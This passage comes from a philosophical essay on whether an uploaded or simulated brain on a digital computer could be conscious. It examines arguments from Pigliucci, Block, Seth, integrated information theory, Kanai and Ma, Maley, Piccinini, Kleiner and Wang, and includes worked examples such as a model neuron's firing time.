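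Searle later argued that syntax is not part of physics, because an observer decides what counts as a symbol. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept this about labels. People could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock prices, but it opens or closes the next transistor whatever they call it. A functionalist can say that consciousness depends on what the transistors do to one another, which isn't up to an observer. So the Chinese Room gives a reason for rejecting premise B, but not a strong one, because it depends on an intuition about the wrong part of the system.

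### Pigliucci's case against uploading

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci uses the simulation objection against uploading. The blogger Disagreeable Me (2013), in *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis*, quotes him from an online debate as saying that scientists understand photosynthesis well enough to simulate its chemical reactions, but that no simulation will ever produce sugar. Disagreeable Me thinks the analogy fails. It needs support, because we know that photosynthesis makes a substance, but not whether consciousness is more like sugar or more like the answer to a sum.

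Pigliucci develops his case in *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), a reply to Chalmers. John Danaher, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), reconstructs one of its arguments:

1. An upload could be conscious only if the mind is computational.
2. The theory that the mind is computational is probably false.
3. So conscious uploads are probably not possible.

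The distinction Campero and colleagues draw exposes a gap in the first step. Even if the theory were false, an upload might be conscious because of something other than its computations.

For the second step, Pigliucci relies partly on Fodor, who came to think that computation explains specialised mental processes but not "global" ones. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the global processes. Danaher calls this little more than an appeal to authority. Pigliucci also accuses computationalists of reading too much into the Church–Turing thesis. Danaher replies that computationalists don't have to assume that the mind could run on a classic digital computer. This defends the theory well, but it doesn't defend classical uploading, which needs a digital computer.

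Danaher finds another argument more promising. According to this argument, engineers would have to know how to build a functional isomorph of a brain to make a conscious upload, and nobody knows how, so conscious uploads aren't possible. This conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be possible even if nobody knows how to do it. The premises would support the more modest conclusion that nobody is yet entitled to expect success.

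Pigliucci is doubtful partly because a simulation might not be an isomorph and partly because the choice of material may be very limited. Neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, and few materials could do all that. He regards it as an empirical question whether silicon neurons could work as well as carbon ones. A functionalist can accept all of this, because functionalism requires only that a material do the right things. This part of his case is therefore an objection to premise C from within functionalism.

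Danaher agrees that there is a serious difficulty here. Engineers who copied everything in the brain would build another biological brain, but if they left something out, it might be something that mattered. They can check from the outside whether an artificial heart does its job, but they can't check for consciousness that way.

Pigliucci also argues that even a conscious upload would not be the original person. Nondestructive uploading clearly makes a copy and leaves the original behind, and destructive uploading differs only in killing the original. This objection applies even if the upload has a mind, so it is also compatible with the computational theories. Danaher points out that Chalmers had already compared the two kinds of uploading in this way, and that the comparison doesn't address gradual replacement.

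### Biological naturalism

Biological naturalists try to explain why simulating consciousness might not produce it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth defines their view as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. He also doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but says it might have to be much closer to a living thing than a conventional computer is.

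Part of Seth's case concerns why people believe in conscious AI. He thinks they associate consciousness with intelligence and language because they prize these as distinctively human, and that some also hope to escape death by uploading themselves. This may explain the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. It also applies poorly to the arguments for uploading, which rely on an emulation's similarity to a brain rather than its intelligence.

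His stronger argument is that brains may do things that aren't computations in Turing's sense. A Turing machine's computation depends on the order of its steps, not on how long they take, but precise timing may matter in a brain. Electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells may matter too. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, require particular materials. If consciousness depends on functions like these, it depends on what the brain does but not only on what it computes. A functionalist could therefore reject premise A.

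Campero and colleagues describe another of Seth's arguments. A living thing must keep regulating its own condition to survive, and this need affects every level of its organisation, down to its cells. He concludes that mind cannot be separated from material the way software can be separated from hardware. If this is right, an emulation of the brain's signals would leave out the activity on which consciousness depends.

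These arguments identify things that computational functionalism might have missed, but they don't show that consciousness depends on any of them. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* warns that many views linking consciousness closely to biology don't settle whether AI could be conscious. He thinks the crucial claim is the "biological requirement", which is roughly that in our world nothing can have experiences without having biological states. Someone could believe that human experience is a biological process and still reject that claim.

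### Roles and what fills them

Block's version of the view relies on a distinction in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (Block, 2001) between functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, and physicalists like him, who identify it with whatever implements that role. For example, global workspace theory explains consciousness as the broad availability of information to the systems that a person uses to reason, decide and speak. For Block, consciousness may instead be the biological process that makes the information available in humans, so a different process might do the same job without being conscious.

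Block applies this idea to machines in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2026). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, he argues that consciousness may require the "subcomputational" biological processes that underlie the brain's computations. An AND gate made with water pipes performs the same computation as an electrical one, but through different subcomputational processes. An upload might likewise perform all of a brain's computations without the processes that make the brain conscious.

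The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block, says that Block would accept chemical reactions different from those in humans if they produced the same physiology. In the interview, Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for thinking and reporting. He thinks machines might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

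Block also describes people who may already experience red and green the opposite way round from others. Two genetic variants each cause a form of red–green colour blindness, and someone with both would have the pigments swapped between two types of cone cell. On certain assumptions about how those cells connect to the rest of the visual system, red things would look to this person as green things look to others, yet the person would behave almost normally. Block says that nobody can test those assumptions. The case also doesn't refute organisational invariance, because the swap changes how the cells respond to light and so slightly changes the person's functional organisation.

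The blogger SelfAwarePatterns objects that whatever fills a role seems to have its own pattern of causes and effects. A chemical reaction inside a neuron has such a pattern, which a more detailed emulation could copy. Block answers that at some lower level we eventually reach something that isn't computational. If that is what matters, adding detail to the emulation won't help, because a simulated reaction would copy only the pattern. The blogger also asks what mechanism Block has in mind and how anyone would know when they had found it.

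Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological naturalism into two types. According to type A, a machine could process information just as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. They argue that nobody could ever know whether this is true. If surgeons replaced a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient's reports would stay the same, as in the replacement argument. No experiment that relies on those reports could then show that the patient was no longer conscious.

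Researchers used electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex to produce simple visual experiences. They know it worked because the patient told them. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that if type A is right, the patient might have reported experiences that never occurred, because the implant lacked the right biology.

According to type B, biology matters because it allows brains to process information in ways that other systems can't. This claim is testable, but its supporters must show both that some feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that machines couldn't do the same. Schwitzgebel describes a similar view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, that familiar kinds of computer can't achieve some large-scale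 ability that consciousness requires. If so, an upload would probably fail in ways other people could notice.

Type B is compatible with computational functionalism, since both are true if consciousness requires a kind of information processing that only living tissue can perform. A type B naturalist can therefore object to uploading without rejecting computational functionalism, by accepting premises A and B and denying premise C.

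Type A does come from outside, and the difficulty of testing it is a good reason for scientists not to build on it. That difficulty offers little reassurance to someone considering an upload, because Klatzmann and Doerig accept that type A could be true. It also affects functionalism. If the patient with the chip would give the same reports on either view, those reports aren't evidence for functionalism over type A. Choosing functionalism because the patient sounds sincere means trusting the reports of people with chips, which the replacement argument also requires. Block gives a reason to question the step from role to experience, but no positive evidence that experience needs biology.

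### Integrated information theory

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes integrated information theory as a third option, according to which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, which starts from axioms about experience and derives the conditions a physical system must meet to be conscious. These conditions concern how the system's parts affect one another, not how it behaves.

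The theory uses two related measures. The first, φ, is zero if dividing the system into separate parts would lose none of its causal structure. A system with a higher φ than any overlapping system is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious. The second, Φ, reflects how rich the complex's causal structure is.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small circuits that do the same thing but, according to the theory, differ in consciousness. Each has three on-off units, counts coins, and gives an output after eight. All three go through the same series of overall states, and only the connections between their units differ. The first circuit is a complex with a high Φ. The second is equally hard to divide, with a φ of 2, but its Φ is much lower, at 3.64. The third has a φ of zero and divides into two smaller complexes.

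Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a simple stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory. The computer can reproduce another system's function completely, yet have a different causal structure. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a system of four logic gates that forms a single complex. A computer with 117 gates can simulate this system perfectly, but the φ of the computer as a whole is zero. The computer breaks up into small groups of gates with trivial structures, which would be the same whatever it was simulating.

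Findlay and colleagues show that the result holds whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that a digital computer might simulate someone's behaviour, possibly even by simulating their neurons, without having their experience. Tononi and Christof Koch had already compared this to a computer simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. In *Consciousness* (2014), they suspect that a real computer would break up into many tiny complexes because each component connects directly to only a few others.

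*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this "a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism", but the objection applies only to some kinds of upload. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

The theory may therefore be compatible with much of Chalmers's replacement argument. The person could remain conscious if each chip affected the others as the neuron it replaced did, and if the chip's own workings didn't disturb the larger structure. The theory would conflict with the argument at the step where one processor takes over the work of all the chips, which Chalmers supports by imagining one tiny person who does everything and keeps written records.

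Chalmers has asked why a conventional computer couldn't have a high Φ at the level of the program. Integrated information theory considers a system at many scales, and a computer can implement the kind of automaton that has a high Φ under the theory. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every scale, because the program's parts affect one another only through components such as the processor.

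Other critics argue that nobody could confirm these verdicts. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits for operating a tollbooth. Both use three bits of memory, and their eight internal states match one to one, but only one circuit has feedback. The circuit without feedback has a Φ of zero. This difference comes from how the designer encoded the eight states in binary, and the paper treats it as a sign of inconsistency in the theory.

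A defender can reply that the different codes require different physical connections, which matter according to the theory. This resolves the apparent inconsistency, but it doesn't provide a way to test the theory, since the two circuits behave identically.

The theory's axioms are not about computers, so Findlay and colleagues derive their conclusion against uploading rather than assume it. But they prove only that a computer and the system it simulates can differ in causal structure. A functionalist can accept the proof and deny that consciousness depends on that kind of structure.

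### When is a simulation more than a simulation?

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think that the simulation objection runs together several different relations between two systems. They distinguish three that matter here:

- **External simulation.** An observer interprets the states of one system as representing the states of another. A climate model simulates a storm in this sense.
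- **Implementation.** A system's physical states correspond to the states of a computation and follow one another as the computation requires. This must hold for the whole range of relevant inputs and disturbances, not only for one run.
- **Intrinsic realisation.** The system implements the computation, and the states in the correspondence are its own. Each must be a real division that affects how the system behaves, not a grouping that an observer has imposed.

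The third condition is meant to exclude the arbitrary mappings by which a rock would count as running any program. Kanai and Ma don't think a duplicate, which also reproduces the original's physical makeup, is necessary. They hold that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. One machine can be both an external simulation of a brain and an intrinsic realisation of its structure, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

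They illustrate the idea with a system that has two on-off variables, x and y, and an on-off input, u. The system's output is x, and its rules are:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. An engineer could build this system with two registers that the machine keeps rewriting. Another design is a one-way circuit, with separate components for x and y at every step up to some limit. A third is a table that lists the output for every series of inputs.

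Within that limit, the machine with registers, the one-way circuit and the table all give the same outputs. But to hold y at 1 in the machine with registers, an experimenter needs to fix only one part, and x will then be 1 from the next step onwards. In the one-way circuit, they must fix a different component for each step. The table may contain nothing that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the machine with registers has the original's internal structure.

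For a machine to realise a brain's structure, its states, the ways of disturbing it and the ways of reading out the results must all match the brain's one to one. Disturbing any relevant part of the machine must then have the effect that the matching disturbance would have in the brain. It follows that if a property such as having a certain experience depends only on intrinsic structure, and a machine realises the brain's structure, then the machine has that property if the brain does.

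They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies. If experience is stable, meaning that it changes by at most L times any small change in structure, then a machine whose structure is within ε of the brain's will have experiences within Lε of the person's. This version states precisely the assumption needed to treat a close approximation as good enough, but it gives no reason to think that experience is stable.

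Kanai and Ma use the result to argue that critics must identify the structure a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. The result doesn't show that consciousness depends on intrinsic structure, or that an ordinary computer could realise a brain's intrinsic structure.

Integrated information theorists meet this demand, so Kanai and Ma need a different answer to them. They object that the theory's supporters start with a computer's hardware components, although the computer's natural units might be combinations of many components. They also question the assumption that a system is conscious only at the scale where it is most integrated. Without that assumption, a computer might support experience at the scale of its simulated neurons as well as at some finer scale. But dropping the assumption alone wouldn't be enough if, as Campero and colleagues say, Φ is low at every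 scale. Kanai and Ma don't claim that the assumption is false, and they offer no rule for choosing the right scale.

Their reply to the water analogy is less convincing. They say that simulated water can do what water does within its own domain, such as making a virtual body float. This shows that something simulated can play a causal role like water's, but people who upload themselves want real experiences, not states that play the causal role of experiences in a virtual world. The reply works only if playing that role is enough for real experience, which critics deny.

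If someone's only argument is that a simulation isn't the real thing, it is fair to ask what structure the simulation lacks. This question is less effective against biological naturalists such as Seth. Kanai and Ma allow that if metabolism or electromagnetic fields matter to consciousness, they are part of the structure that a machine must realise. If structure is defined that broadly, Seth could accept their result, and it would give no reason to expect an emulation to be conscious. If structure includes only what a computer could share with a brain, the result favours uploading but assumes that biology doesn't matter in its own right.

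Biological naturalists have not identified exactly what an upload would lack, but supporters of uploading face the same demand for specifics, and they have not identified a structure that is enough for consciousness. Someone considering a procedure that would destroy their brain has good reason to ask the supporters for an answer first.

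## Could the brain compute in a way that digital computers do not?

Someone who accepts computational functionalism can still deny premise C, that a digital computer can perform the brain's computations. Several authors argue that brains compute in a distinctive way. For uploading, the important question is whether a digital computer could compute that way too, or could only predict the results.

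### Spikes are not digits

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog. As computationalists, they accept that neural processes are computations in a generic sense. But digital computation requires strings of digits, and analog computation, as they define it, requires signals that vary continuously. The typical neural signal is a spike train, a series of brief electrical pulses. The train isn't continuous, because each spike either happens or doesn't. It isn't a string of digits either, because the features that matter to other neurons, its rate and timing, vary by degrees.

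One could try to read a spike train as digits by dividing time into slots and writing 1 for each slot with a spike and 0 for each slot without one. With slots of 10 milliseconds (ms), spikes at 1 ms and 19 ms give the string 11, and so do spikes at 9 ms and 11 ms. But a neuron may respond more strongly to two spikes 2 ms apart than to two spikes 18 ms apart, because the effect of the first spike has had less time to wear off. If so, the string leaves out timing that affects the neuron's response. The string would be the right description only if the brain had a clock that marked out the slots and the exact moment of a spike within its slot made no difference.

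In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini reports that no mainstream study of neural systems has found discrete time steps. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because some artificial neural networks take in and put out digits without working in discrete steps internally. The nature of neural signals is stronger evidence. In The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), he points out that neural computations depend on the frequency of spikes or their fairly exact timing, neither of which is a feature of digital signals. He allows that some neural computations might be digital, or nearly so.

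Firing rates also don't make the brain an analog computer in Piccinini's sense, which requires variables that can take any value within a range. A neuron fires a whole number of times in a tenth of a second, so its rate over that interval can take only certain values. People call firing rates analog in the looser sense that they rise and fall by degrees.

The evidence about spike timing is less complete than the evidence about firing rates. *Reading spike timing without a clock* (Panzeri, Ince and colleagues, 2014) reports that the precise timing of spikes in sensory neurons carries a good deal of information about a stimulus, and that adding up the spikes over longer periods loses or degrades it. The paper also says it is unclear whether the networks that receive those spikes can use the information. Neurons deeper in the brain don't have the stimulus's start time to measure spikes against,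 as an experimenter does. Even if timing matters little, the claim that neural signals are not digital could still be true, since a firing rate isn't a string of digits either.

### Eighty-six volts

The philosopher Corey Maley thinks the brain is an analog computer rather than a digital one. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) illustrates the difference with the number 86. A digital computer represents it as 01010110, using eight circuit elements, each at 5 volts for a 1 or 0 volts for a 0. An analog electronic computer represents it with one element at 86 volts. The analog computer uses a higher voltage for a larger number, whereas the digital computer represents the number's digits, using the same two voltages whatever the number's size.

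On Maley's account, a device computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and is sensitive only to the physical property that does the representing. In a circuit that represents with voltages, changing the voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer can't. His neural example is the noctuid moth, whose ear produces spikes more often as a bat's calls grow louder. The spike rate represents the loudness, so one magnitude represents another, and the moth's circuitry uses the rate to choose a manoeuvre. The moth steers away from the sound at low rates and flies erratically or folds its wings at high rates.

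Maley and Piccinini disagree less than their labels suggest, because they define "analog" differently. For Maley, an analog representation can move in steps, like the hand of a clock that ticks once a second but still shows the time by its angle. Piccinini requires analog signals to be continuous, but he says he agrees with Maley's main conclusion given Maley's definition.

Maley adds that digital computers can approximate analog computations, and that their need to approximate shows that they compute in a fundamentally different way. Approximation alone can't show this, because a digital computer that keeps four decimal places approximates one that keeps eight, and both may follow the same method. The difference between analog and digital representation is better evidence, but it may or may not matter for a mind.

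### A model neuron

A simple model neuron makes the issue concrete. Its voltage starts at rest, and a constant input drives it towards a level 20 millivolts (mV) above rest. The further it is from that level, the faster it rises, with a time constant of 20 ms. If V is the voltage above rest and t is the time in milliseconds, then

dV/dt = (20 − V)/20, which gives V(t) = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

The neuron fires when V reaches 15 mV. At that moment e^(−t/20) has fallen to 1/4, so t = 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

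A digital computer can simulate the neuron by working out how fast the voltage is rising, assuming that it rises at that speed for a short step, and then repeating the calculation. With 5 ms steps, each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The voltage goes from 0 to 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67 and then 15.25 mV, so the simulated neuron fires after five steps. Shorter steps do better:

| Length of step | Simulated neuron fires at | Error |
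|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 2.7 ms early |
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 0.3 ms late |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | less than 0.03 ms early |

The programmer can make the error in the firing time as small as they like. But a program that evaluated 20 × ln 4 would be more accurate than any of these simulations, without stepping through the intermediate voltages. So we can't judge from the accuracy of the firing time how closely the process inside the machine resembles the one inside the neuron.

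An electronic circuit could be physically more like the neuron than the program is, because it would have a voltage that rises, whereas the program rewrites a stored numeral 277 times. With a 100-kilohm resistor and a 0.2-microfarad capacitor, the circuit would have a time constant of 20 ms, so the voltage across the capacitor would follow the same curve as the neuron's. Ordinary components can be off by several per cent, however, which would make the circuit less accurate than the program with 0.1 ms steps.

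Whether the program performs the neuron's computation depends on what the two must have in common. For Maley, the type of representation is part of the computation, so the program performs a different one. Chalmers's conditions for implementation concern states and how they affect one another. Under these conditions, the stored value could count as the neuron's voltage if it affects the rest of the system in the same way, at whatever level of detail matters. The mathematics of the example is consistent with both views.

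### How much precision does a brain use?

Defenders of digital uploading can reply that finite precision is enough because brains are noisy. Just before the model neuron fires, its voltage is rising by 0.25 mV per millisecond, so a random fluctuation of 0.1 mV would move the spike by about 0.4 ms, more than ten times the error of the finest simulation in the table. If real neurons fluctuate that much, no other neuron can depend on a spike arriving at exactly 27.726 ms, and a simulation that gets the time slightly wrong loses nothing the brain could have used. The simulation would need its own fluctuations of about the same size and pattern, which a computer can supply with random numbers.

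Campero and colleagues cite a result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate, though an analog computer could. Nobody knows whether brains do anything like this, or whether consciousness would need it. Noise makes it less likely that they do, because if noise blurs a process's values after a few decimal places, the process can't easily use the later digits.

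The noise reply is convincing about what the neuron does, but it does little to show that the simulation performs the same computation. An uploader can use the replacement argument here, because the chips that replace Joe's neurons could calculate digitally inside. Someone who can't believe that Joe would be so wrong about his own experiences therefore has a reason to think that analog representation inside the neuron isn't essential. That reason is weaker when a single processor does the work of all the chips.

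### Computing on time

The order of a program's steps doesn't determine how long they take. Brains have to act at the right moment, so some critics conclude that brains don't compute. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein (2023) conclude instead that time can be part of a computation.

Their main example is the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a games console. The beam in an old television draws each line of the picture in 63.6 microseconds, without pausing. The console had too little memory to store the whole picture, so the program had to change the graphics while the beam was partway across the screen. A change made too early or too late spoiled the picture. The dots that Pac-Man eats are round in the arcade but oblong on the Atari, because the console couldn't draw round ones in time. Someone who knew only the abstract rules of the game couldn't explain why the dots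 are oblong.

In what Ritchie and Klein call real-time computing, the right output at the wrong time is a wrong output. They consider the objection that a timeless computation could give both the output and the time it is due. They reply that this doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers the output at that time. They also deny that their argument about timing would make cost or beauty part of a computation, since an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly.

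Piccinini gives the critics a different reply. He says that descriptions of computations leave out real time, rather than the computations themselves, and that descriptions of other processes leave it out too. The t in a differential equation doesn't correspond to any number of seconds until someone chooses a unit, and the same is true of the steps of a Turing machine. Nobody can build a working computer without considering how long its parts take to operate.

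Both replies are consistent with premise C, because the Atari was a digital computer and it met its deadlines. But they add the condition that an emulation must keep pace with whatever it interacts with. An emulation that ran a hundred times too slowly couldn't catch a ball with a robot arm, however exact its calculations. It might do better in a virtual world slowed by the same factor, because deadlines in Ritchie and Klein's sense come from the other things a device has to work with, and slowing everything together would preserve the relative timing of the signals. Their argument gives no reason to think that an experience must last a particular number of seconds.

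### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the differences between brains and digital computers are more fundamental than the code or the clock. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, they propose "biological computationalism", a position meant to lie between computational functionalism and the view that only living things can be conscious. Milinkovic summarises it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), which lists three properties of computation in the brain.

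The first feature is that the brain's computation is hybrid. Spikes are discrete, but they arise from continuously changing voltages, chemical gradients and ion flows, and they change these in turn. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives further examples from the paper. The branches of a neuron combine incoming signals before they reach the cell body, and the electric field around a group of neurons can make nearby neurons more or less likely to fire without a synapse connecting them.

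Milinkovic and Aru also describe computation in the brain as "scale-inseparable". In a conventional computer, engineers can change the hardware and keep the software. Milinkovic and Aru think the brain has no such boundary, because activity in ion channels, branches, circuits and the whole brain depends on activity at all the other scales. For instance, a chemical process inside neurons involving the enzyme protein kinase A can build up slowly until it triggers an abrupt change in a whole network. Their view contradicts the scale-separation condition on Sandberg's list.

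Finally, computation in the brain is metabolically grounded. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Milinkovic and Aru argue that this tight budget shaped how it represents things, how it learns and how its scales fit together. *The case against medium independence* (The Brains Blog, 2024) makes a related argument that making a computation independent of its medium is wasteful, because it gives up some of the information processing that the material could do. Conventional computers even need fans to remove the heat they produce. Since brains must save energy, we should expect them to use whatever processing their material offers.

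This is a good reason to expect neurons to use chemistry that no engineer would have chosen, but not to rule out a machine that does the same work using more power. Also, not everything in a computing system is part of its computation. Piccinini gives the example of temperature regulation, which every computer needs but which isn't part of any program it runs. Milinkovic and Aru therefore have to show that a given process, such as the one involving the enzyme, is part of the computation and doesn't only keep the cells that perform it running. Their most persuasive examples are the fields and branches that change when neurons fire, because these affect the signals themselves. But a simulation can include them too, so they increase what it has to contain without showing that a digital computer couldn't run it.

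Milinkovic and Aru argue that a digital machine would only simulate the process. Milinkovic writes that in brains "the algorithm is the substrate". He can't mean this literally, since he denies that consciousness belongs only to carbon-based life. A literal reading would confine each computation to the material in which it occurs, so an octopus could never compute what a human computes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* interprets the proposal to mean that a biological style of organisation may be required, and that other materials could have it if they reproduced the three properties.

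Biological computationalism is therefore an objection from within computationalism, so long as "computation" is broad enough to include the hybrid kind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further, arguing that metabolism itself is decisive for consciousness, rather than how mechanisms are organised. On that view, a machine could reproduce the whole computational structure of a biological mechanism and still lack what matters for consciousness. This contradicts premise B, even for hardware modelled on the brain.

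### Kleiner's proof

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to derive a limit on digital minds from computational functionalism itself, using the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between "immortal" and "mortal" computation. An ordinary program is immortal because it can run on another machine when the first one breaks. Hinton described a learning system that is mortal because it uses the quirks of its own hardware, such as unknown variations in how its parts connect. The values it learns are useless on any other device, so what it has learned is lost when the hardware fails.

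Kleiner's definition relies on instruction sets. A processor's instruction set specifies the basic operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another line of the program. A computation is immortal if it consists of operations from some reference class like this, combined and put in order. Any computation that isn't immortal is mortal. Two claims then do most of the work:

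- If a computation is immortal, every system that performs it can also perform the reference operations from which it is built.
- If computational functionalism is true, then for an experience such as pain there is a computation, c\*, that every system capable of the experience can perform.

Kleiner assumes that some conscious system can't run the instruction set of any existing programming language. People can follow written instructions, so Kleiner suggests other animals as examples. The assumption seems reasonable. Brette (2026) goes further in *The Brain, In Theory* and argues that neither a brain nor a person is literally a computer, because neither is programmable.

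The proof has three lemmas:

1. c\* is not a program. Suppose it were. Programs are immortal, so every system that performs c\* could perform the operations of an instruction set. The animal performs c\*, since it can feel pain, but it can't perform those operations. That is a contradiction.
2. c\* is not a Turing computation, because anyone can write a program for any Turing computation, and the first lemma shows that c\* isn't a program.
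3. c\* is not immortal, because every immortal computation is a Turing computation. So c\* is mortal.

The weak point is the claim that whatever performs a program's computation must also support its instruction set. A fixed circuit can add two binary digits, with one gate for the sum and another for the digit to carry. A laptop can run a program that does the same addition, and its instruction set includes operations for fetching data, comparing numbers and jumping between lines. The circuit performs the addition without being able to do any of those things.

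Kleiner could answer that the circuit and the program perform different computations that compute the same function, a distinction made in a note in the paper. This protects the claim in the first lemma by using a strict standard for when two computations are the same, but the second lemma needs a looser standard. A program that imitates a Turing machine has to fetch data and jump between lines, which the Turing machine doesn't do. If those extra operations make it a different computation, then writing a program for a Turing computation doesn't make that computation a program.

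Another way to save the claim is to count only the operations that a program uses. The adding circuit is then no counterexample, because it can do everything that a program with one addition requires. But a brain would also count as running some program if even one of its neurons fires only when two others do, because that neuron performs the operation AND. It would then be very hard to find a conscious animal that can't run any program.

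The three lemmas also reduce "mortal" to meaning only "not a Turing computation". Kleiner holds that all programs are immortal, that all immortal computations are Turing computations and that all Turing computations are programs, which makes the three classes identical. This excludes one of his two readings of Hinton, on which a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation whose details no programmer fully knows. It also leaves out Hinton's central idea, that a mortal computation dies with its hardware. Every creature capable of pain has to be able to perform the computation c\*, so c\* can't die with any one creature's body.

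Even a sound proof wouldn't rule out a conscious upload on a digital computer. Kleiner acknowledges that immortal computations might realise a mortal one, much as a program might realise a process that isn't itself a program. Nobody has yet worked out the theory of mortal computation needed to determine whether they can.

### Wang's dilemma

In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, the philosopher Wang Huaping (2026) applies the idea to uploading. Wang criticizes debates about whether an upload would be the same person for assuming that it would be conscious. Wang argues that consciousness is probably a mortal computation because it shares three features that Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston attribute to such computations.

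- *Dissipativity.* The system must keep taking in energy and giving off entropy in order to work at all. Wang notes that the brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia and coma.
- *Idiosyncrasy.* The system's settings are the result of its own history and only work in its own material. Wang sees a parallel in the way that every experience is an experience for some particular subject.
- *Degradability.* The system wears out and eventually stops, as consciousness does in degenerative disease and death.

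Wang concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload's computation is immortal, the upload isn't conscious, so there is no point in making it. If the computation is mortal, the upload's consciousness is tied to its own material and history, so it belongs to the upload and not to the person who was uploaded.

Wang argues that gradual replacement doesn't escape the dilemma. A silicon part might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but it wouldn't regulate itself, respond to chemicals or deteriorate as the neuron would have. Each replacement removes a little of the structure that made the system this particular subject. Wang anticipates the objection that metabolism also replaces the brain's material, so by his reasoning we would all be dying continually. He answers that a living brain makes those changes itself and so maintains its own organisation, whereas engineers replacing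 neurons would be reconstructing that organisation from outside.

Dissipativity and degradability don't distinguish brains from conventional computers, since a laptop also needs power, gives off heat and eventually breaks. Wang's argument requires energy flow to be part of the computation in a brain but only a condition for it in a laptop. The evidence from anaesthesia doesn't show this. A brain might use less energy when unconscious because its neurons are less active.

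Idiosyncrasy is more of a threat, but Hinton's example shows only that learned settings are useless without the hardware they suit. If engineers also recorded the hardware's quirks, a simulation could include both. They might be unable to measure everything they needed, which would be a problem for premise D, that a scan can recover the computations. The parallel with subjectivity doesn't help much either. A conscious upload would have its own experiences, as anyone does, but that doesn't settle whether it is the person who was scanned. The "it, not me" half of the dilemma is an objection to premise E, that the person survives.

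### Which hardware would do?

Campero and colleagues say that if consciousness requires something only analog processing can do, then any uploading that preserves consciousness is impossible. That is true of uploading to a digital computer. But they also note that the same argument leaves neuromorphic machines open, and an uploader could use one of those. Most of the objections in this area restrict the choice of hardware without ruling out uploading altogether:

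| Source of the objection | What the hardware would need | Could analog or brain-like hardware do? |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini and Bahar | Signals whose rate and timing matter as they do in spike trains | Yes |
| Maley | Magnitudes that represent magnitudes | Yes |
| Ritchie and Klein | Reliable timing | Yes, and so could a fast enough digital computer |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Hybrid processing, with scales and energy use bound together | Yes in principle, though no existing machine may qualify |
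| Kleiner | A mortal computation, or a way to realise one | Yes, if it performs the right one |
| Wang | Dissipation, idiosyncrasy and degradability | It could be conscious, but it wouldn't be the original person |

The first of these answers depends on neural computation being medium independent. A post on The Brains Blog holds that all computation, whether digital, analog or neural, is medium independent because different physical processes can always map onto the same computation. *The case against medium independence* calls Piccinini's version of this claim contestable for analog computation. If the critics are right, a new material might have to share particular physical properties with neurons, which could leave very few materials to choose from.

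Switching to analog hardware would also bring back Hinton's problem in a practical form. Digital chips suppress the small differences between components, which is why the same file works on millions of them. Analog components keep those differences, so engineers who had recorded the strength of every synapse in someone's brain couldn't just load the numbers into an analog machine. They would have to adjust each component until it behaved as the original had, and repeat the process for a backup.

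## Would a brain scan capture the computation that matters?

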